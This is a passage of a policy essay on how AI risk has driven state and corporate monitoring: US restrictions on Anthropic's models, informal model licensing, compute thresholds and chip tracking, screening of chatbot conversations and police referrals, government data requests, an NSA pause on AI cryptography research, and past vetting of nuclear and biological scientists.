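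The legal case was doubtful for at least two reasons. The military intelligence rule applies only to listed countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners from every country. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, the numbers used to compute them. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export.

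The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. According to Harvard Law Review, existing rules on software count against this argument. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls about a week later, leaving the courts little time to settle the matter.

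Emergency law would have given the government an even weaker case, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act protects the free flow of "informational materials," a limit that export control law lacks. Looking only at declared emergencies would miss one of the most forceful restrictions that an American government has placed on AI.

The letter restricted access and did not order monitoring. But to obey it without shutting the models down, Anthropic would have had to learn every user's nationality, which amounts to a know-your-customer rule. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* that, after the company worked with regulators, the models also came back with a new classifier to block attempts to exploit them. An official security alarm thus led to more automated screening, though a company does it. The ban ended in less than three weeks, but the company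 has no obvious reason to remove the classifier.

Fear of AI may not have been the only motive. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February, when it labelled the company a supply chain risk. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that officials were not seriously frightened by the model and wanted to punish Anthropic. If so, the episode is poor evidence that AI risk has become an accepted emergency, but it does show how easily a government can use a security power against a company it dislikes.

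### Licensing without a licensing law

Trump's June 2 order asked companies to let the government examine their most powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. It ruled out "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." An article in Just Security argues that he could not lawfully have created such a requirement unless an existing statute or a new law authorized it.

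Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and shared the partners' names with officials. The administration approved a broad release on July 8. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion from the other side of the political spectrum.

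The argument depends on why OpenAI agreed. The company described the limited release as a short-term step towards wider availability, and it may have wanted good relations with the government anyway. But it had just seen the government use its power against a competitor, which lost two products overnight, so OpenAI's agreement is hard to regard as purely voluntary.

The administration reportedly finished its framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. This secrecy makes it hard to tell how much monitoring is happening. The Congressional Research Service expects that participating companies may face probing questions about their training data, model design and safety test results.

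Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells predicted that a government would need securitization before it could control all highly capable models. By the autumn of 2026, the United States had something close to that control over a few companies, under an order that stressed voluntary cooperation. The prediction may have been wrong, but it could still be right if the audience that mattered was a handful of executives, who had to accept the government's demands but didn't have to believe its account of the danger.

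An arrangement like this is harder to end than a bad law because it has no published expiry date and needs no vote to continue. It also gives officials bargaining power, as the James Madison Institute warns, because a company that needs approval to earn money will make concessions to get it. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical president who gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other. Under secret rules, the public might never find out.

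### Should officials wait for a disaster?

Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Frazier warns that both state and federal officials may invoke emergency powers too early. He does not oppose planning for a catastrophe. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) examines how state governments could keep working after an AI disaster, and treats which powers legislatures would need, and for how long, as questions to settle in advance.

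In 2026, officials acted against Anthropic before any catastrophe because of what a model might help someone do, which supports part of his argument. But they used permanent export law, so limits on emergency powers alone, such as a stricter test for declaring an emergency, would not have stopped them.

Others think waiting is the greater mistake. In 2023, The New Republic's *The Best Safeguard Against Artificial Intelligence Is the Constitution* urged the president to declare a national emergency at once. The government would place nonvoting directors on the boards of leading AI companies, with the right to read every internal document about AI development. These directors would send the president regular risk reports to pass on to Congress. The essay argues mainly that competing companies cannot be expected to pause on their own, and that a 5 percent chance of extinction would be intolerable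 in any other industry.

The order would expire after a year unless, after a review by the secretary of defense, it was renewed because of security concerns the directors had identified. This gives the people doing the monitoring a large say in whether it continues. The essay also suggests that in a true emergency the president could ignore a Supreme Court ruling against the plan, in which case the expiry date would offer little protection.

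Some make a more careful case for acting early. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) argues that an AI catastrophe might not be obvious at first, and that by the time it was, it could be too late to respond. It therefore calls for flexible frameworks to be in place beforehand. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants mandatory incident reports, powers to investigate, and a defined government response before the next major incident. These proposals would create more monitoring than exists now.

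The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a clear, temporary power to restrict such models, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Under such a law, Anthropic could have learned what it was accused of, and a judge could have checked whether the danger was real.

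## How far would monitoring of computing power have to reach?

Most plans for monitoring compute begin with a few very large data centres. Whether monitoring could stay limited to them depends mostly on how quickly developers learn to train equally capable models on fewer chips. On the newest published estimate, a model that takes about 29,000 advanced chips to train now would take about 290 chips two years from now and three chips four years from now.

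### Why chips are the favoured target

Algorithms, data and finished models are all easy to copy. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the best openly released models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Chips, by contrast, are physical, expensive and very hard to make.

In the 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry and colleagues made the first full case for governing AI through computing power. They argued that governments can detect large stocks of chips, count them and deny them to particular users, and that very few companies make the chips.

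The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes the AI chip supply chain in its November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Nvidia designs most AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all of the most advanced processors in them, and probably only two or three factories can run the process that most of them need. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Having so few companies involved makes monitoring easier, but this advantage may not last because China is building its own supply chain.

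Compute is also a proxy for what models can do. The treaty's drafters would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Regulators can at least estimate in advance how many operations a training run will take.

Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, argues that tracking chips now would cost little and would keep open the option of stopping AI development later. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, but chips are spreading to more countries and owners, and he thinks this would be hard to reverse. He suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and steering them to cloud services. He also notes that a government needs largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI as to halt it. He sees this as a reason to build the infrastructure, but it also means that a system built for a mild purpose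 could later serve a much more drastic one with little new equipment.

### From a form to the chip itself

The mildest measure is requiring developers to tell one agency about very large training runs and their safety test results, as in Biden's 2023 order. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, a developer planning a run above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP) would have to give an international body all its training code and supervised access to all its data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve the run in writing before it began. They might see health records or trade secrets, but they could not take storage devices away. The treaty would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than developers used for some near-frontier models of 2025.

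A chip registry shows who has computing power and where, but not what they do with it. Under the treaty, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster above a set size, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and register its chips by type, quantity, location and, where possible, serial number. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would still count until the international body certified their destruction.

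The main argument for checking chips' locations directly is that smuggled chips would not appear in an honest owner's records. In one common design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. The US Chip Security Act would require some form of location check on exported AI chips, to stop smuggling to China. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method, which could be as mild as a periodic audit (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

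In mid-November, Congress was still considering whether to add the bill to the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia had told him privately that it could implement the rules.

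The committee's text covers chips that go to foreign countries or change hands there, so the US government would not learn from it where Americans keep theirs. But if manufacturers built the mechanism into every chip, a later Congress could fairly easily extend the rule to domestic owners. Barnett wants governments to be able to require a mechanism that nobody can switch off and that lets a new chip work only if its location can be verified.

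Inspecting data centres is more intrusive, because inspectors see the equipment and may learn commercial or military secrets. The treaty would require governments to keep registered clusters within 12 hours' reach of an international airport. Foreign inspectors might get less physical access to sensitive sites, where monitoring would rely more on automated checks. The United States and Russia accepted hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years of the START I nuclear treaty, so rivals can agree to such inspections. However, data centres are also used by thousands of unrelated businesses.

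The most intrusive measures check what a chip is computing. Some do this from outside, by tracking power, heat and network traffic. Training usually needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also insist on cables too slow for large-scale training to be practical. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that reports the amount of computation to the chips' custodian and to an international agency, which would not reveal a customer's data. Under the treaty, operators might have to declare each job and let inspectors rerun it, which could expose that data unless the method protected privacy. The treaty also allows for a switch that disables the chips remotely.

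The treaty's drafters expected a less intrusive method, secure monitoring mechanisms on the chips themselves, to take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they thought governments would need inspectors on site or would have to turn the chips off. A government that acted suddenly in an emergency would therefore have to start with the most intrusive methods, while one that prepared slowly might be able to rely on remote checks.

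### How quickly the threshold falls

Suppose a government decides that the models that developers can now train with 10²⁶ FLOP are dangerous, and wants to monitor anyone able to train one. An Nvidia H100, the chip the treaty uses as its unit of measurement, can perform up to 989 trillion operations per second in a standard number format. A training run might achieve 40 percent of that, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

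In 100 days, one chip would complete about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations. The 10²⁶-operation run would need about 29,000 chips to finish in that time, and a 10²⁴-operation run would need about 290. At the treaty's 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 chips, the hardware would cost about $900 million for the larger run and $9 million for the smaller one.

Better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. The treaty's drafters assume, based on a 2024 study, that the compute required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold tied to a given capability would fall a hundredfold in 4.2 years.

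The newest estimate is in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which Anson Ho published in February 2026. Ho's best guess is a factor of ten a year, with an 80 percent chance that it is between two and 50. The hundredfold fall would take two years at a factor of ten, 6.6 years at a factor of two, and about 14 months at a factor of 50. The table shows how many H100s the 100-day run would need at each rate.

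| Yearly fall in compute needed | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2-fold (low end of Ho's range) | 29,000 | 14,500 | 7,200 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| 3-fold (2024 study) | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 | 1,100 | 360 |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 29,000 | 2,900 | 290 | 29 | 3 |
| 50-fold (high end of Ho's range) | 29,000 | 580 | 12 | under 1 | under 1 |

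At Ho's central rate, monitoring would start with the largest AI developers, cloud companies and perhaps some government laboratories. Two years later it would have to cover startups, universities and ordinary companies with a few million dollars' worth of chips. After three years it would reach small firms and individual research groups, and after four, some hobbyists. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* also finds that a dollar buys about 49 percent more AI chip performance each year, so by the fourth year the necessary hardware might cost less than $20,000. Monitoring would also have to cover people who rent chips, which is why some governments want know-your-customer rules for cloud companies.

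Smaller data centres would also be harder to find. The treaty's drafters think one with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably not much harder. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. If the number of chips needed falls tenfold each year, the run in the example would need fewer than 100 after about two and a half years. Satellite images and electricity use would then be less helpful, and officials would have to rely more on sales records, interviews with technicians and police investigations.

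### How far to trust the table

The evidence behind these rates is weak, and Ho calls it "pretty shoddy." Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, and models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly for the benchmarks to show long trends. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found that the compute needed fell by between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but describes the method as quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets the figure in its title by tracking which model reached each level of capability with the least compute. On Ho's range alone, the run could need anywhere from less than one chip to 3,600 chips three years from now.

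The rate may also not be constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that better algorithms help small training runs much less than large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, efficiency may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade, compared with an earlier study's estimate of 22,000-fold overall. If that is right, the compute needed should fall more slowly as runs get smaller. But even the three-chip run in the table uses about a million times more than 10¹⁶ FLOP, so the slowdown may come too late to help. The study did not test the effect of better data, which Ho thinks accounts for most of the progress.

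Some of the gains come from distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. A ban on larger models would leave no new ones to train small models from, so the threshold might fall more slowly under strict controls than it does now.

AI systems that do AI research could speed up that research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether the research could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers, and found that it did in 49 percent of simulations. The biggest uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ about tenfold.

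*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses OpenAI's own data to examine how badly the company's models predict unseen code after their first stage of training. This error, called loss, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs could explain part of the change, so this finding does not give a new efficiency rate, but it is a reason to doubt that the older estimates are too high.

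A limit could also be set on loss instead of compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and that each company pass a limit only once it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit would not need to be lowered as algorithms improve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the discussion but sees drawbacks in using loss. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Measuring loss also requires access to the model, so it would not help a government find an unknown developer with 290 chips.

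### Could monitoring stop at data centres?

The most capable models still need vast amounts of compute, which is one reason to think monitoring could stay narrow. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and, at the rate in the example, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two days. If the growth trend continued, the largest runs would grow 25-fold over two years in which the compute needed for a fixed capability fell a hundredfold.

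A threshold could therefore rise with the frontier and cover only a few companies. Such a threshold makes sense if the danger comes from having a better model than everyone else, or from abilities that appear only in the largest models. In cybersecurity, for example, defenders with the newest model may be able to fix flaws before attackers with an older one find them. A rising threshold makes much less sense for biological weapons, because a model that can guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen does not become safer when a better model exists.

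Better defences could make a given AI capability less dangerous. If hospitals secured their networks and DNA suppliers screened every order, a government might be able to raise its threshold. The treaty's drafters doubt that defences will always keep up, and suggest that biological weapons may be much cheaper to attack with than to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, they expect attackers to be ahead for a time.

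The draft treaty allows thresholds to be raised or lowered. The head of its technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto. The automatic expiry is a good safeguard against entrenching an emergency tightening, but either country could also block a later relaxation.

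The simplest way to keep monitoring narrow is to set a minimum cluster size and ignore anything smaller. The treaty sets this minimum at 16 H100s or their equivalent. Its drafters calculate that such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴, using more optimistic assumptions than those in the example. Very few individuals own that many chips. Smaller groups of chips could stay where they are, though governments would make "reasonable efforts" to notice anyone combining them into a larger cluster.

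This is the closest any of these proposals comes to a firm stopping point, but it could still change. The drafters think the limit might have to fall to eight chips, and the treaty lets the technical body propose that change. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and say it would certainly not be morally desirable. They state this principle clearly in their argument for the treaty, but the article that sets the size does not include it as a limit.

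The other proposals commit to less. Aguirre would let the international agency lower the computation limit to compensate for better algorithms. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists which compute governments would need to monitor after a halt as an open research question. The Chip Security Act applies only to exports, so it sets no size threshold for monitoring domestic owners.

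Barnett considers lowering the size limit if developers learn to train dangerous models across many small, separate clusters, though he acknowledges that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive. He also suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, or that intelligence agencies could search for the operators. He thinks compute-based controls would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Monitoring would then end because it had failed, which wouldn't protect people from intrusion while it still worked.

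A data-centre limit has another weakness, even without progress in training. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it. Barnett thinks that if the weights of a catastrophically dangerous model leaked, governments would have to monitor even small clusters, and might fail. Deleting the original would not be enough, because nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain. This is probably the best argument for monitoring large data centres early, since success there could spare everyone else much more intrusive monitoring later.

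Any fixed threshold for monitoring means accepting some risk from the machines below it. The draft treaty is meant to avoid this by restricting research that would make small clusters dangerous. That would leave most computer owners alone but require governments to watch researchers.

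## How are AI users and researchers monitored, and who wants more?

By late 2026, the leading AI companies were screening users' conversations, storing some for years and reporting a few to the police. Most of this did not depend on any emergency law. Governments watched AI researchers less closely, but the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, was reportedly considering security clearances for some of them.

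### What happens to a conversation

Automated systems check what people send to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says the classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. The company also looks for patterns across a user's conversations, since a single message may seem harmless. Trained staff read what the systems flag, and can dismiss the case, send it for further investigation or ban the user. If staff see an imminent and credible risk to other people, they notify the police.

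Anthropic may store a flagged chat for up to two years and the scores its safety systems gave the chat for up to seven. Since June 2026, the company has also kept every prompt to its most capable models, and every answer from them, for 30 days, flagged or not. Some business customers had agreements that Anthropic would retain nothing, but according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, those terms now apply only to earlier models.

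Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* also applies its data retention rule to future models of similar ability. If "similar" means a fixed level of ability, the rule will eventually cover most of what the company sells, much as a compute threshold tied to one capability covers smaller and smaller clusters over time.

Some users also have to prove who they are. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that may require a passport or other official photo ID and a live selfie. Anthropic may ask for it when users try to use certain capabilities, or during routine integrity checks. An outside firm, Persona, holds the images, but Anthropic can view them when needed and must hand them over if the law requires it. Anthropic adopted this know-your-customer rule voluntarily, and so far it covers only a few uses.

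Companies limit access to the most dangerous capabilities. Since May 2025 Anthropic has run classifiers on its strongest models to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached the "critical" level in cybersecurity, it planned to offer the strongest cyber capabilities only to trusted testers at first, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

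### Mostly ordinary crime

Fear of catastrophe explains only some of these measures. It clearly motivated the weapons classifiers, the limits on cyber capabilities and the 30-day storage rule. The identity checks serve several purposes, including preventing abuse and complying with the law. Police referrals mostly concern threats by one person against a few others, which would be a police matter even if no AI were involved.

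Child safety produces far more reports than anything else. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. In the third quarter, it made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement about possible violence, or about one for every 300 child-safety reports at the first half's quarterly rate. Federal law requires American providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they find it, but doesn't require them to look for it. OpenAI does look for it. Its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes a new detection tool, released in November, and the company's support for police investigators.

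In 2025 OpenAI chose not to refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Its 2026 policy describes crisis helplines, alerts to parents in rare cases, and a planned feature that would let adults name someone to contact.

Most of this monitoring would therefore exist even if nobody had ever worried about AI catastrophe, which counts against the second step of the argument. The Paris School's account fits better, because the screening grew through company policy and ordinary law. But because the screening already exists, a government facing a real emergency would not have to build a monitoring system from nothing.

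### Should companies have to report dangerous users?

OpenAI's blog post about users in distress, *Helping people when they need it most*, revealed that staff might refer users to the police for planning to harm others. In August 2025, people angrily objected that OpenAI was reporting too much, as Al-Sibai described in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*.

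Six months later, OpenAI was criticized for reporting too little. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months before and had decided against telling the police. Canadian ministers summoned the company to explain itself. OpenAI's current criteria let staff report someone who has not discussed a target, a method and a time.

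Supporters of a legal duty often compare it to the duty many American states place on therapists. In the Tarasoff case of 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) makes this comparison in a Chinese account of a Florida case, in which a young financial analyst told ChatGPT in detail how he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, and detectives matched the chats to texts he had sent her. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have acted, but the threats were specific and she was already trying to block his calls.

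Other cases are less clear. Police in Brazil arrested a farmer after OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information on. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, and he spent 54 days in custody (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies, which could have changed how they interpreted the messages.

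OpenAI has not published how many of its 200 referrals led to charges or how many concerned people who turned out to be harmless. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but, as Rijo points out, has not committed to including those figures. Anthropic has also begun to report users. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge over violent ideas she shared with the company's chatbot, Claude. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two such reports in six weeks, one about an alleged threat to the company's chief executive, and finds no published threshold for either.

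A legal duty could force companies to publish a threshold and apply it consistently. It would also lead them to report more people if they faced a penalty for each missed threat but none for a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 of a chatbot's 800 million users are planning serious violence and give signs of it. A system that catches all 800 but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest would flag about 80,000 harmless people, or 100 for every dangerous one. Human reviewers could dismiss most of the false alarms, but they would have less reason to under a strict duty.

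Child-safety reporting already has a version of this problem. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed police, platforms and the clearing house for a 2024 report, and found that officers were overwhelmed by the number of reports and struggled to tell which were urgent. Huxiu also warns that people with violent thoughts may stop talking about them, including people who could have been persuaded to get help.

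### How governments obtain chat records

OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2025) sets out how governments can obtain user data. American officials need a search warrant or its equivalent for conversations, and a subpoena, court order or similar document for other data. In an emergency that threatens someone's life or physical safety, OpenAI may hand over data without any of these. Officials can also ask the company to preserve records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a warrant. Foreign governments often have to go through treaties. OpenAI tells users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional.

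The number of government requests for OpenAI user data is small but growing quickly. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024 lists 71 requests in its three main categories. OpenAI received 309 in the same months of 2025 and 794 in the first half of 2026.

| Period | Non-content data | Conversations and other content | Emergency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
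| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

That is an elevenfold rise in 18 months. ChatGPT's user base also grew substantially over the period, but by far less. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests and only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic received two requests for content in those six months.

The police now seem to learn about more users from OpenAI's referrals than from warrants. The company received about 73 content requests a quarter in the first half of 2026, and made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one warrant can cover several accounts. A judge has to approve a warrant, while company staff decide whether to make a referral. American law lets companies volunteer data in an emergency and decide how to look for emergencies.

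### Could private screening become a state system?

Extending the classifiers would be easy technically but harder legally, at least in the United States. The Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches, restricts the government and anyone acting as its agent, but it does not stop a company from searching its own service. If Congress ordered AI companies to scan every conversation for crimes, defendants could argue that the companies had become government agents and needed warrants. In 2016 a federal appeals court accepted a related argument, holding that the child-safety clearing house was itself a government body.

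This gives American officials a reason to keep the scanning voluntary. That protects users from a government order to search everyone, but it does little about informal pressure. After the government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June 2026, a company might hesitate to refuse officials' request to scan for another kind of conversation.

People who had no part in collecting stored records also seek access to them. In May 2025, a federal court hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The order was meant to preserve evidence for newspapers and had no connection with safety. It ended that September, but for four months OpenAI had to keep chats it had promised users it would delete.

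So far there is more evidence that states are gaining access to private monitoring than that they are taking it over. Screening has also widened, mostly in response to violence and child abuse. Anthropic created a 30-day store of every conversation with its most capable models because of catastrophic risk, and that store would be a tempting source for investigators.

### Plans for watching researchers

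MIRI's draft treaty goes much further than any current rule. It would have governments ban research that could advance AI towards superintelligence or help developers get around the limits on chips, including work on more efficient training methods. Mathematics and computer science departments do such research too. A technical body would help decide what the ban covers, and enforcement could use measures like those on Scher's list.

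Others want to vet laboratory staff so that AI can advance without rivals stealing it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that the leading laboratories would need security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom for employees to leave. A RAND report on protecting model weights, published the same year, recommended insider-threat programmes. These plans cover fewer people than MIRI's because they apply to a handful of laboratories and not to outside researchers. They could last just as long, since rivals will always want to steal the best models.

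### The pause on cryptography

Cryptography gave the US government a reason to act sooner. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI who were testing unreleased models found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. The sources said Google's work nearly stopped in November, and one said Anthropic had been on hold since October. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, confirms the request but says it is unclear whether every company complied.

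Besides considering a pause, the NSA had reportedly shown companies draft rules that would require clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and let the agency see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They wrote that they were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They did not mention a pause. They defended research into weaknesses, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

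Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more accommodating, telling a podcast the next day that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide who sees such findings and when. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that some industry figures and independent experts also thought controls would harm national security. Foreign cryptographers at American companies could lose access to their own work if officials classified it.

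There is a good case for a short delay, because publishing a way to break common encryption before websites and banks have replaced it puts their users at risk. The delay could end once they have replaced it. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, but some organizations will take longer, and spies may already have stored old messages, hoping to read them later. Clearances and a first look for the NSA would not have such an obvious end, since someone can always look for flaws in the new encryption too.

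VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes delays them, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime." The justification is the security of American communications. The audience was again a few companies, so nobody had to persuade the public that AI threatens humanity.

### Three earlier attempts to vet scientists

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, soon after the discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada strengthened support for secrecy. The law made nuclear weapons information secret by default and required the FBI to investigate the character, associations and loyalty of people who would have access to it. The new Atomic Energy Commission inherited more than 40,000 workers, most of them employed by contractors.

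Some vetting was plainly necessary. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who joined the Manhattan Project with the British team, gave the Soviet Union detailed plans of the bomb. British security officers had an old report that he was a communist but cleared him anyway, and the Americans relied on their word. A serious check might have kept him out. The same kind of attention to people's associations also led the Atomic Energy Commission to withdraw J. Robert Oppenheimer's clearance in 1954. The energy secretary annulled that decision in 2022 because the process had been flawed.

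Nobody has a good measure of how much the Act slowed science. The closest evidence comes from the Second World War, when the US patent office imposed secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders kept sensitive inventions out of view but also reduced later inventions that built on them. Officials cancelled nearly all the orders when the war ended, which shows that large-scale secrecy can be temporary. The nuclear rules, by contrast, have lasted 80 years. Congress loosened them in 1954 to allow private nuclear power, but weapons information still does not automatically become public with age. That restriction remains justified because an outsider could still misuse a bomb design.

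The vetting of scientists who handle dangerous pathogens also followed an attack. In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people. Investigators had no complete list of laboratories that held the bacterium, because earlier rules had covered transfers but not possession. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 created a register and required FBI checks on everyone with access. The laws also barred several groups from access, including people with serious criminal convictions and citizens of countries that the US government considers sponsors of terrorism. The system is permanent and covers thousands of people in a few hundred laboratories.

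The register closed a gap, and the checks have turned away a small number of people with disqualifying records. But the FBI concluded in 2008 that the anthrax letters were sent by Bruce Ivins, a respected anthrax researcher at an Army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. He had kept his access for years after the checks began. In 2012 the government responded by adding ongoing assessments of people who work with the most dangerous agents.

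Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues measured the rules' effects in 2010 by comparing papers on anthrax and Ebola with papers on a common bacterium that the rules did not cover. More people were publishing on both anthrax and Ebola, and collaboration had mostly grown, although the researchers had expected a decline. But authors left the field faster than before, and each paper cost about two to five times as much in research funding. The rules may not explain all of that increase, because Congress was also spending heavily on biodefence, and a sudden increase in funding usually buys less research per dollar.

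In November 2018, the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign of prosecutions meant to stop economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets for China. By late 2021, MIT Technology Review had identified 77 cases and about 150 defendants. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, and many of the cases against academics were about undisclosed links to Chinese institutions.

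The initiative caught some spies, including Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who was sentenced to 20 years for trying to steal aircraft engine technology. But several cases against university scientists collapsed, and the department ended the programme in February 2022. An official review found no evidence of bias, but it also found that the programme's name and the choice of cases had created a harmful perception of bias.

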